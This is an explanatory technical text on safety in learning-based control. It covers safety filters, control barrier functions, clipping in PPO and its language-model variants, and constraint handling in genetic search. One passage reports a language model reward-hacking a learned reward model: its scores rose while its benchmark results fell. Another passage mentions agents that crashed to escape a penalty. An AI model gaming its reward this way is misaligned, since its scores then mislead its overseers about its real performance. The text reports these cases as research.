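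The zero-violation result does not cover the random episodes used to collect data for the prediction network, and those episodes could end in a violation. For a real plant, Dalal and colleagues suggest setting a more conservative limit and having a backup controller take over when the plant reaches it.

A more accurate prediction network did not always make a better safety layer in these experiments. When the training data came from repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions had smaller errors but the layer was less safe. Engineers therefore can't judge a safety layer by its average prediction error alone.

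Looking one step ahead is not enough for a fast cart with weak brakes. At 3 m/s and with ten decisions a second, the cart moves 0.3 m per step. A layer that only requires the next position to be short of the wall will not intervene until the cart is about 0.3 m away, but the cart needs 4.5 m to stop. Moving the next position back by 0.1 m would then take a deceleration of 20 m/s². The formula has no term for the motor's limit, so its output would call for that deceleration even though the motor can deliver only 1 m/s². Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough to restore safety, given some slack at the boundary.

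### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the filter act early enough by limiting how quickly the system may approach the edge of its safe region. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and the filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, but close to the edge it may fall only slowly. If the inequality always holds, h is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

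Suppose the controller can set the cart's velocity u directly. The cart is at position p and the wall is at 1, so the engineers take h = 1 − p, the remaining gap. The gap shrinks at the rate u, and with α = 2 the rule becomes u ≤ 2(1 − p). A cart that starts at 0 may move at up to 2 m/s at first, 1 m/s when halfway, and 0.2 m/s when 0.1 m remains. Even if the learner's output is always clipped to this limit, the gap after t seconds is e^(−2t), so the cart never reaches the wall.

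Now suppose a slope or a gust of wind adds 0.3 m/s that the engineers left out of their model, and that the wall is just a line on the floor that the cart can cross. A cart that always moves at the highest permitted speed settles where 2(1 − p) + 0.3 = 0, at p = 1.15. This is 15 cm past the line, even though the filter works as designed on every step.

A robust version subtracts the largest expected push from the permitted speed. The table shows the point the cart settles at or approaches under each of three rules.

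| Rule | No push | Push of 0.3 | Push of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 2(1 − p) | 1 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| u ≤ 2(1 − p) − 0.3 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.1 |
| u ≤ 20(1 − p) | 1 | 1.015 | 1.025 |

The second rule restores the guarantee for any push up to 0.3, but without a push the cart stops 15 cm short. This rule is the same as the original with the wall moved to 0.85. If the push is 0.5, the cart crosses the line again.

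The third rule's larger α makes the correction stronger, but it also requires harder braking and more frequent updates. To follow u = α(1 − p), a cart has to brake at α² times the remaining gap. With brakes of 1 m/s², it can do this only over the last 25 cm when α is 2, and only over the last 2.5 mm when α is 20. If α is 2 and the filter updates its command every 0.75 seconds, a cart that starts 1 m from the line moves at 2 m/s until the next update and overshoots by half a metre. To avoid overshooting when α is 20, the interval can't be longer than 0.05 seconds.

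For a cart with limited brakes, the barrier function has to include the stopping distance. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the maximum deceleration, the engineers can use

h = d − v²/(2a).

Under full braking, d and v²/(2a) shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. A cart that starts with h at or above zero therefore always has a safe command available. The cart 2 m from the wall at 3 m/s has h = 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, so no filter can keep it from hitting the wall. Stolz and colleagues imposed the same condition, h ≥ 0, on their simulated vehicle.

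The guarantee from a barrier function holds however good or bad the learner is, which is its main advantage over a penalty. But it depends on the function h, the model, the sensors and the brakes. For example, if a sensor reads the cart's position as 10 cm further from the wall than it is, the original rule lets the cart settle 10 cm past the line.

*Learning-based control under constraints* (He, 2026), a doctoral thesis, compares penalties with filters for systems that switch between several linear modes, and finds that filters offer stronger safety guarantees and apply more broadly. For general nonlinear systems, the usual filters need a model that predicts how the machine will respond, which engineers may not have. The thesis develops barrier functions of both the state and the action, which can be learned from recorded transitions without such a model. Learning introduces errors, so the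 thesis also analyses how errors in the learned function affect safety, as a basis for tightening the constraints. Like subtracting 0.3 from the cart's permitted speed, this tightening requires a bound on the error.

Engineers can also try to reduce the error while the machine runs. Ceusters and colleagues note that accurate constraint functions are hard to write in advance, because an energy balance has to include every input and output, and that they become less accurate as equipment ages. They updated these functions from new data during training. In their simulation, this let the learner find a slightly better policy, at 104.9% of the benchmark compared with 103.4% with fixed constraints. But the controller's actions help produce the data used to update the limits, so the learner is no longer fully separate from the enforcement of its limits.

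## Clipping a learner's updates

A filter on a controller's output can stop a bad command, but it does not stop training from making the controller worse. Engineers also clip quantities inside the training process, and they use the word for four different operations:

| What engineers clip | What this limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient | the size of one plain gradient step | the sum of many steps, and the resulting behaviour |
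| The reward | the score for any one action | the real damage an action does |
| The probability ratio, in PPO | the incentive to change an action's probability further | how far the probability actually moves |
| The last time step of a simulated run | where and when the run ends | everything the learner does |

### Gradients and rewards

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold and keeps its direction. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists it among nine details of a standard PPO implementation that the original PPO paper barely describes. In that implementation, the threshold is 0.5 for the combined gradient of all the weights.

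With a clipping threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.001, one plain gradient step can move the weights by at most 0.0005, but 10,000 steps in the same direction can move them by 5. Under the Adam optimiser, the threshold doesn't limit even a single step this way, because halving every gradient leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged.

A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a cart's network scores braking at 1.0001 and accelerating at 1.0000, and the cart takes the higher-scoring action. A tiny update can reverse the order, and the cart then accelerates towards the wall instead of braking.

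Reward clipping changes the objective. The same PPO code typically limits each reward to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. Suppose one controller scrapes the wall in two runs out of 100, with a penalty of 10 each time, and another smashes the cart into it in one run out of 100, with a penalty of 2,000. Their average penalties per run are 0.2 and 20. If the engineers clip rewards at −10, the averages become 0.2 and 0.1, so training favors the controller that smashes the cart.

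### The last time step

Simulators advance time in steps, so an agent can pass through a wall before the program registers the collision. Clipping, as Fairbank (2013) describes it in *The Importance of Clipping in Neurocontrol by Direct Gradient Descent*, corrects this error. The simulator calculates the fraction of the last step at which the agent reaches the boundary, stops it there and counts only that fraction of the step's cost. If a cart is 0.2 m from the wall and would move 0.3 m in the next step, the fraction is two thirds.

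Without this correction, the gradient can be useless. Suppose an agent moves 1 m per step towards a straight wall 5.5 m away, and the cost is the distance it travels. It should travel 5.5 m if it heads straight for the wall and 5.85 m if it heads 20° to one side. An unclipped simulator stops it only after six whole steps, so the cost is 6 at every angle up to about 23° and the gradient is zero.

If the cost also includes how far forward the agent ends up, the gradient points the wrong way. After six steps, an agent that veers to the side is slightly less far forward than one that went straight, so veering seems better. Shorter time steps don't help, because they shrink the jumps in the cost but leave the slopes between them just as misleading.

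In one of Fairbank's experiments, a simulated spacecraft had to land gently using little fuel. Clipping made learning more stable and improved the results for two algorithms that differentiate the simulator's equations, and it still mattered when the time steps were a hundred times shorter. In another experiment, a controller was scored on how long it could balance a pole on a cart. Both algorithms learned this task consistently with clipping but could not learn it without clipping.

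Engineers don't need the correction if every run has the same length, or if the algorithm, like PPO and others in its family, does not differentiate the simulator. The correction makes the gradient accurate, but it does not restrict what the learner can learn.

### The trust-region bound

Ratio clipping comes from a theorem about how far a policy can safely move before the learner needs new data. Suppose an old policy μ has collected a batch of runs, and the learner wants to use them to judge a new policy π. For each recorded action, it calculates the ratio

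r = π(a|s) / μ(a|s),

which compares the new and old probabilities of action a in state s. It also estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average in that state. The average of r·A over the batch, called the surrogate objective, rises when the new policy makes good actions more likely. But the recorded states are those that the old policy visited, so the surrogate becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away.

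The theorem puts a limit on this error. In the form given by Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, it is

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ E[rA] / (1 − γ) − 2γξD² / (1 − γ)².

Here ξ is the largest possible absolute advantage. D is the total variation distance between the old and new policies in the state where it is largest. This distance is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is certain to earn more reward than the old one.

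The first term is at most 2ξD/(1 − γ), so the right-hand side can be positive only if D is less than (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, the theorem can't guarantee an improvement if the update moves more than about 1% of the probability in any state. The policies within such a limit form a trust region.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) introduced this approach to deep reinforcement learning. It limits the average KL divergence between successive policies, so each update requires solving a constrained problem, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls highly inefficient. PPO replaced the constraint with an objective that ordinary gradient methods can optimise.

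### PPO's clipped objective

PPO runs the current policy, records its actions and their probabilities, and estimates the advantages. It then takes several gradient steps on the same batch before it collects new data. The steps maximise the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where ε is often 0.2. The table shows what one action contributes to this average:

| Ratio r | Contribution if A = 1 | Contribution if A = −1 |
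|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 |

Making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely does not increase the objective any further, and neither does cutting a bad action below 0.8 times its old probability. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If a bad action has become 1.5 times as likely, the objective still has a slope that lowers the ratio. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that the method performed extremely badly without the minimum.

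The objective is flat once the ratio passes the limit in the favoured direction. The original paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), accurately describes the clip as removing the incentive to move the ratio outside the interval. But a flat objective provides no gradient to bring the ratio back inside.

Suppose a policy chooses a good action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and its single weight w starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50%. With a step size of 0.1, gradient search stops after nine steps at a ratio of 1.22, just past the limit. With a step size of 10, the first step raises the probability to 99.3% and the ratio to 1.99. The gradient is then zero, so the policy stays there for the rest of the batch.

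### Early evidence that the clip leaks

Engstrom and colleagues point out that this can happen in any PPO run. Every ratio starts at 1, so clipping does not affect the first step on a batch, and the length of that step depends on the optimiser and the slope. When they trained PPO on a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, but the average KL divergence stayed well controlled. A few actions can therefore change a great deal while the average change remains small.

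The average tended to rise during training in a version of PPO without the extra code-level details. In the full version, which used the same clip, it peaked halfway through training and then fell. Those details also affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Engstrom and colleagues found PPO's performance indistinguishable with and without the clip.

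Wang and colleagues identified another way for ratios to go out of range. All actions share the same network weights, so a step that improves one action also changes the others. An action whose ratio is already out of range contributes no gradient, but the gradients from similar actions can push its ratio further out. The condition for this held in 25% to 45% of a million samples, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios rose above 4, although the limit was 1.2.

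They also proved that the policy can change drastically even if the ratio stays within its limits. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the new policy uses 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the recorded action is the first one, its ratio is 1. But the third action has become impossible, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

Their replacement, Truly PPO, uses the KL divergence to decide when to intervene, and beyond the limit it gives the objective a slope that pulls the policy back. In their benchmark tests it performed better than PPO and needed less data. They prove that optimising the new objective guarantees steady improvement, but this again depends on the solution condition, and gradient search may not find the optimum.

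### Rare and common tokens

Language models made the problem with ratios more visible. Their actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, chosen one at a time from a vocabulary of around 100,000. Most tokens are very unlikely at any given point. Developers often train these models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that takes several answers to the same question and uses each answer's reward minus the group average as its advantage.

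Qi and colleagues show how a ratio misjudges changes in such a large vocabulary:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | PPO with ε = 0.2 | Probability moved | A limit of 0.15 on probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | clipped | 0.0099 | passes |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.808 | passes | 0.19 | blocked |

The change that PPO allows moves about 19 times as much probability as the one it clips. The problem also affects tokens that are only moderately rare. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *BandPO* that a token's probability can rise by only 0.016 from 0.08 before PPO clips it. To allow a rise of 0.4, engineers would have to set ε to 5, which would place no upper limit on a token that already has a probability of 0.8.

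This matters for learning because the rare tokens can be useful. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens GRPO clipped most often included many numbers, mathematical symbols and words that organise an argument, such as "Wait" and "Since". Removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training considerably more efficient.

### Limiting the probability moved

Their replacement is divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO). It blocks a token's gradient if the divergence at that token already exceeds a threshold and the update would push the policy further away. Calculating the full divergence over the vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well.

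Both versions can only underestimate the true divergence. In the example with three actions, the simpler version measures no change because the sampled action's probability stays at 0.5. Like PPO, DPPO removes gradients without pulling the policy back.

To isolate stability, Qi and colleagues first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems it was known to be able to solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually answer all of them correctly. DPPO came close to a perfect score. Two methods with no limit on how far the policy could move collapsed during training, even though learning rates in such work are tiny, around one millionth.

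A method that clipped its ratios also collapsed, because it used the wrong probabilities as the baseline for those ratios. One program generates the answers and another does the training, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. The method used probabilities that the training program had recalculated, while DPPO uses the ones that produced the answers. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to recalculated probabilities, it collapsed too.

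They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise one of the unlimited methods. They found that they only had to block updates on below-average answers where a token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a very small share of updates seems to have caused the collapse.

In five larger experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 problems, DPPO learned faster and reached better final results than GRPO with a raised upper limit. GRPO collapsed in one of the five.

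These results are good evidence that DPPO trains more reliably, but the trust-region theorem does not explain them. Qi and colleagues derive a version of the theorem for language models, in which the deduction is 2ξT(T − 1)D² for answers of up to T tokens, with ξ now the largest possible reward. For 8,000 tokens, this version can guarantee an improvement only if D is below about 0.000125. DPPO's thresholds for how much probability can move are 0.15 and 0.2, more than a thousand times as large. At 0.2, the threshold Qi and colleagues used in most of the larger experiments, DPPO would allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

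They also prove a bound based on the average divergence, which suits long answers better. The penalty it subtracts is always at least twice the largest possible gain in the surrogate, so the bound limits how much an update can reduce performance but can never guarantee an improvement.

### Other variants, and the case for PPO

Li and colleagues keep the ratio clip but calculate its limits separately for each token from a single trust-region radius. Measuring the radius by total variation gives the same rule as the simplest version of DPPO, but their experiments used KL divergence. On a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 17.6% with the standard clip, 20.5% with a raised upper limit and 22.0% with the new limits. They acknowledge that the KL version takes extra computation and that using one radius for every token is a compromise.

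*A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires r − 1 − ln r to stay below a threshold. A threshold of 0.07 keeps the ratio r between 0.671 and 1.422. A token's probability can then fall from 0.99 to 0.66, a larger change than the one Qi and colleagues warn about. Both papers report better results than with the standard clip, so benchmark gains don't show which changes are dangerous.

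Wu and colleagues also tuned the ordinary clip carefully. Over three training runs of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, their rule averaged 23.4% on the same kind of problems, the best of five ordinary clips averaged 22.6%, and the usual setting of ε = 0.2 averaged 19.8%. The difference between the first two is within the variation between runs. A clip derived from the full KL divergence, which is closer to the theory, scored 19.1%.

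PPO was arguably never meant to enforce an exact limit. It offered an approximation to TRPO that needs less computation, and it trains well. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, explains that the clip cannot guarantee a strict trust region but that PPO still raises reward consistently. In that comparison, models trained with PPO or one of two variants beat their base models on every task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which does without the clip, also describes clipping as an approximation that avoids TRPO's heavy computation.

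This is a good defence of PPO as a training method, but it does not justify citing ε as a bound on how much a controller can change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tracking the approximate KL divergence during training, because a policy can still shift destructively with clipping on.

### Small changes can be unsafe

Even an exactly enforced trust region would limit only the size of each change, and a small change can still be dangerous. If a cart's old policy never accelerates near the wall and its new policy does so with a probability of 1% at each decision, the update has moved only 1% of the probability. Over 100 such decisions, however, most runs will include a burst of acceleration towards the wall. Qi and colleagues prove more generally that the divergence between whole sequences can be as large as the sum of the divergences at each step.

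The trust region also moves with the policy, so small updates can still add up to a large change, as with the cart whose x fell by 0.1 m at a time. The theorem that guarantees improvement doesn't prevent this, because it concerns reward. If the cart's reward depends only on its time to the mark, every step from x = 2 towards x = 1 increases the reward, even though the cart hits the wall harder each time.

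A trust region can also block a safe change. If the current policy drives into the wall, the best update may be large, and a strict limit makes the learner crash more times before it reaches the better policy.

The same problem appears when the reward is a learned proxy. Qi and colleagues trained a language model with DPPO on the scores of a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark that compares answers with those of a reference model. After 150 training steps, its length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%. By step 450 the average reward-model score had climbed further, from 51 to 70, but the later versions did worse on AlpacaEval, even though DPPO had applied its limit throughout. Qi and colleagues attributed the decline to reward hacking and reported the version from step 150.

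## Genetic search under constraints

PPO and similar methods improve one policy by following a gradient, whereas genetic search needs only a score for each candidate. Designers can restrict the search by controlling which candidates survive, but bad candidates still appear, and often the only way to identify one is to run it.

### The algorithm step by step

A basic genetic algorithm works as follows:

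1. Generate a population of random candidates, each written as a string of bits or a list of numbers.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Select parents, favouring better scores. In tournament selection, two candidates drawn at random compete, and the better one becomes a parent.
4. Cross pairs of parents by joining part of one to part of the other.
5. Mutate the offspring, for example by flipping each bit with a probability of 1%.
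6. Form the next population, mostly from the offspring, and return to step 2.

In their guide for engineers, *Genetic algorithms in control systems engineering*, Fleming and Purshouse consider a population of 20 to 100 candidates enough for most applications. In their example of a typical new generation, 70% are offspring, 20% come from the old population and 10% are new random candidates. Many genetic algorithms always carry over the best candidate unchanged, which is called elitism.

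### Why safe parents can have unsafe offspring

Traditional crossover and mutation operators change a candidate's numbers without checking whether the result satisfies the constraints, so two feasible parents can produce an infeasible child. *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (Caraffini, Kononova and Corne, 2019) describes these operators as "blind to constraints".

Suppose a cart drives toward a wall and brakes at 1 m/s², and its controller consists of a cruising speed and the distance from the wall at which braking starts. One parent cruises at 1 m/s and starts braking 0.6 m from the wall, which is safe because it needs 0.5 m to stop. The other cruises at 3 m/s and starts braking 5 m from the wall, which is also safe because it needs 4.5 m. If crossover combines the second parent's speed with the first parent's braking distance, the child hits the wall at 2.8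 m/s.

The first generation of a genetic search may have no feasible parents. Surry and Radcliffe (1997) note in *The COMOGA Method* that the feasible region of a highly constrained problem is often a negligible part of the search space. If one random candidate in 10,000 is feasible, an initial population of 100 has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) of containing a feasible candidate. An even chance would require about 6,900 candidates.

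### Handling infeasible candidates

The simplest rule, known as the death penalty, discards every infeasible candidate. It leaves the objective unchanged but ignores which candidates came close to being feasible. In the example above, it would discard the whole initial population 99 times out of 100.

Penalties keep infeasible candidates in the population but worsen their scores. A static penalty uses the same coefficients throughout the search. One version has a separate coefficient for each level of violation of each constraint, so five constraints with four levels each need 20 coefficients. A dynamic penalty grows from one generation to the next. *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019) explains that this lets candidates violate constraints almost freely at first. An adaptive penalty changes in response to the search, for example to the number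 of feasible candidates in the population.

*A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) lists drawbacks of static, dynamic and adaptive penalties. Static penalties need many problem-specific settings. With dynamic penalties, the search can settle on an infeasible candidate, or on a feasible one far from the best. Adaptive penalties add their own parameters.

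Repair turns an infeasible candidate into a nearby feasible one. For the original cart, whose braking point x must be at least 2, clipping would raise any smaller x to 2. The program can write the repaired value back into the candidate or use it only for scoring. Surry and Radcliffe say that writing it back usually speeds up local improvement but makes infeasible regions harder to cross. They cite anecdotal evidence for writing it back about 5% of the time.

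Designers can sometimes choose an encoding that can represent only feasible candidates. If the string stores how far x lies above 2, every crossover and mutation gives a feasible cart. Fleming and Purshouse call this the most efficient approach where it is possible. Both repair and encoding require designers to know where the boundary is. That is easy for a rule such as x ≥ 2, but usually impractical for a limit on wing pressure, which a program can check only by running a fluid-flow simulation.

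Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a way to compare candidates without any penalty coefficient in 2000. Under these feasibility rules, a feasible candidate always beats an infeasible one, the better objective decides between two feasible candidates, and the smaller violation decides between two infeasible ones. The table ranks four braking points for the original cart under different methods, with 1 as the best rank:

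| | x = 2.25 | x = 2 | x = 1.9 | x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the mark | 1.94 s | 1.83 s | 1.80 s | 1.75 s |
| Overrun | none | none | 0.2 m | 1 m |
| Rank by time alone | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank with the death penalty | 2 | 1 | discarded | discarded |
| Rank with a penalty of 0.1 s per metre | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank under the feasibility rules | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The penalty here is too weak, so a cart that hits the wall ranks first. The feasibility rules put the right cart first, but they rank x = 1.9 below x = 2.25, although 1.9 is closer to the best choice. Over many generations, this preference can make the population too uniform too early, which Rahimi and colleagues name as the main weakness of such rules.

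Stochastic ranking, another method from 2000, makes the preference less strict. It sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours. When at least one of the two is infeasible, it compares them by objective with a set probability, such as 45%, and otherwise by violation. A fast cart that barely overruns then has a fair chance of becoming a parent. This helps when the best solution lies on the boundary of the feasible region, because the search can approach it from both sides.

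Surry and Radcliffe's own method also mixes the two criteria at random, but it adjusts the odds to keep a fixed share of the population feasible. On a standard set of constrained problems, it was the only evolutionary method that found feasible solutions in every run. On industrial problems it performed about as well as carefully tuned penalties.

### What the convergence theorems cover

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, proved that the basic genetic algorithm, which can lose the best candidate it has found, does not converge to the global optimum. Convergence here means that the probability of having the best possible string in the population tends to 1. The algorithm does converge if it is changed to always keep the best candidate found so far.

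The proof relies on mutation. If each bit flips with probability p, a string of l bits turns into another string that differs in H places with probability

pᴴ(1 − p)ˡ⁻ᴴ,

which is always above zero. Every possible population therefore keeps some long-run probability of occurring, including those without the best string. The search finds the best string again and again, but it also keeps losing it. With 100 bits and a mutation rate of 1%, mutation alters any given string 63% of the time.

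If the program also stores the best string it has found, the probability that the stored string is the global optimum does tend to 1. Let δ be the smallest chance, from any population, that the next generation contains the optimum. The chance of not finding it within t generations is then at most (1 − δ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* gives conditions under which elitist algorithms converge in search spaces of any kind.

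However, δ can be extremely small. Suppose a string has 1,056 bits, the search is stuck 20 bits away from the optimum, and no intermediate string scores well enough to survive. At a mutation rate of 1%, a single offspring has exactly the right 20 changes with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵. A computer that tested a million offspring a second would need about 10³¹ years on average to find the optimum. A program that guesses whole strings at random and keeps its best guess also converges in Rudolph's sense, so the theorem isn't evidence that selection or crossover helps.

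The 1994 analysis assumes that every string is feasible and that scores are fixed. With constraints, the stored candidate converges to whatever the ranking puts first. Under the feasibility rules, this is the best feasible candidate, if one exists. Under a weak penalty, it can be a controller that drives the cart into the wall. If scores vary from run to run, elitism can also preserve a candidate that scored well only by chance.

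Caraffini and colleagues write that only a few algorithms in this family have a general proof of convergence, and that most other proofs require rather restrictive assumptions.

### How the penalty affects running time

Engineers also need to know how long a search will take. Zhou and He (2007), in *A Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms for Constrained Optimization Problems*, show that a suitable penalty coefficient produces the same comparisons as a feasibility-first rule. Evolutionary algorithms benefit greatly from a high coefficient in some of their examples and from a low one in others.

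A small packing problem shows why. A bag can hold 10 kg. Items A and B each weigh 10 kg, and they are worth 10 and 12. The search starts with A in the bag, adds or removes one item at a time, and accepts a change if the score does not fall. The score is the total value minus a penalty for each kilogram over the limit:

| Penalty per kg | A only | A and B | B only | Where the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
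| 0.5 | 10 | 17 | 12 | A and B, which is too heavy |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | B, the best choice |
| 5 | 10 | −28 | 12 | A |

With a penalty of 5, the search cannot pass through the overloaded bag, so it can reach B, which has the best score, only by swapping both items in a single mutation. With 100 items, each changing with a probability of 1%, that happens about once in 27,000 offspring. If the escape needed ten particular changes at once, it would happen about once in 2.5 × 10²⁰ offspring. Zhou and He found that the average time to solve the knapsack problem, a larger version of this one, ranges from polynomial to exponential depending on the penalty coefficient.

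Some problems have a known safe penalty coefficient. *Improved Runtime Results for Simple Randomised Search Heuristics on Linear Functions* (2020) analyses problems with n yes-or-no choices, where the objective adds up the weights of the chosen items. No total can exceed n times the largest weight, so a penalty of (n × the largest weight) + 1 per unit of violation ranks every infeasible candidate below every feasible one, while still distinguishing small violations from large ones. Designers can calculate this coefficient only because they know how large the objective can get.

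Tight bounds on running time exist for some very simple cases. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the (1+1) EA on LeadingOnes with Constraints*, study an algorithm that keeps a single string of n bits and replaces it when a mutated copy is at least as good. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and the string may contain at most B ones. The expected time grows in proportion to

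n(n − B) log B + n².

With B = n, the constraint has no effect and the search time grows as n². With B = n/2, it grows as n² log n, so the constraint slows the search only moderately. No comparable formula is available for a neural controller whose score comes from a simulator.

### Protecting the machine while controllers evolve

Genetic search usually scores a controller by letting it run the machine or a simulation of the machine. On a real machine, selection can't prevent damage during the test, because it removes a bad controller only afterward.

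Sazonov, Del Gobbo and colleagues, in *Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller* (2003), got around this in the inverted-pendulum simulation described earlier, which had a rod on a cart and a conventional safe controller as a backup. The learning controller was a neural network with 33 weights, stored as a string of 1,056 bits, and the population held 100 such strings.

Each candidate took control with the cart centred and the rod upright. A switch returned control to the safe controller if the cart moved more than 10 cm from the centre or faster than 20 cm/s, or if the rod tilted by more than 5.7° or turned faster than 115° per second. The safe controller then had five seconds to restore the starting position.

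The score was the sum of the squared errors in position and angle over the test. If the switch ended a test early, the score included the largest possible error for the remaining time, plus an extra tenth of the test's length. A candidate therefore couldn't improve its score by failing quickly, unlike the agents that crashed to stop a proximity penalty. After 500 generations, Sazonov and colleagues tested the final candidates 20 more times and chose the one with the best total, which made it less likely that the winner was just lucky.

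The simulated pendulum never failed in 50 test runs. Compared with the safe controller, the evolved controllers reduced the root-mean-square error by about 21% for the rod angle and 49% for the cart position. They did this by alternating the motor between its extremes, which made the cart and rod move faster. Fifty runs without a failure are good evidence that the switch worked, but they are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% per run.

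Sazonov and colleagues point out that mutation and crossover create faulty controllers in every generation, so the population does not become safer as its best member improves. The safe controller must therefore stay ready to take over throughout the search. They also call for more research on where to set the switching limits, since the safe controller must be able to recover from any state just outside them. The evolved controller has learned only inside those limits, so it may need the same protection once it is in use.

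*Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces* (Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson, 2023) tests two kinds of protection against unsafe actions. Action masking sets the probability of every action known to be unsafe to zero before the controller chooses. Run-time assurance simulates the chosen action one step ahead and substitutes a backup action if the next state would be unsafe. Each intervention lowers the controller's score, so selection favours controllers that need fewer of them.

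They evolved populations of 30 small neural networks for up to 500 generations and trained PPO with the same protections. The tasks were to balance a pole on a cart that had to stay within a boundary, cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and fill a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. These are some of the results:

| Task | Protection | Genetic search | PPO | Speed-up in training |
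|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart within 0.25 of the centre | run-time assurance | 158.5 of 200 steps | 199.9 | 12 times |
| Cart within 0.5 of the centre | masking | 200 of 200 steps | 196.4 | none |
| Lake of 32 × 32 squares | run-time assurance | 54% reached the goal | 0% | 366 times |
| Lake of 32 × 32 squares | masking | 100% reached the goal | 100% | 266 times |
| Knapsack, 50 items | masking | value of 94 | 103 | 22 times |

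Across the 24 combinations of task and protection, genetic search trained 55 times faster by geometric mean. In final tests of 500 episodes each, every action was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception was the cart with the narrowest boundary under run-time assurance, where 96.1% of actions were safe, leaving about six unsafe steps per episode.

The speed comparison is probably somewhat biased toward genetic search. PPO ran with default settings and trained until its average score reached the target, whereas genetic search needed only its best candidate to reach it. In every task, the controller also chose from a fixed list of separate actions, which makes masking easy. A motor with a continuous range of commands would need a safety filter like those used with other learned controllers.

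In both studies, safety came from a part outside the genetic search, and that safety depended on the designers knowing which states or actions were dangerous. Fleming and Purshouse describe another approach, in which the genetic algorithm chooses only the weights for an established design procedure, such as linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) or H-infinity design, and the procedure produces a controller that is stable for the modelled machine. Engineers have used this approach for the magnetic suspension of a maglev train, which is unstable without active control. Fleming and Purshouse doubt that the theory of genetic algorithms alone would satisfy standards agencies for safety-critical uses.

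### Evolving programs with language models

Genetic search can also evolve computer programs, but most random edits break them. Newer systems therefore use a language model to make the edits. Google DeepMind's FunSearch evolved single functions of up to about 20 lines, and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* how AlphaEvolve works. It keeps a population of programs and shows some of the better ones to a language model, which writes modified versions. An evaluator, usually code supplied by the user, runs and scores each version. In the mode they used most, each program is itself a search method, so one slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of mathematical objects. A program might get 100 seconds to improve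 on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds.

The designer of the evaluator faces the old choices about how to handle constraints. In one of the problems, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The evaluator could have counted touching cylinders and scored any illegal arrangement minus infinity, which is a death penalty. A smooth score based on distances made the search faster and more successful.

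Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several, usually after no more than a few hours of preparation. On one simpler problem, many runs with a cheap language model beat the best published bound at a cost of a few dollars. AlphaEvolve did best on problems that can be solved by combining standard ideas in the right way, and Georgiev and colleagues think it is probably unsuited to problems where progress requires a deep new insight.

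### Programs that exploit their evaluators

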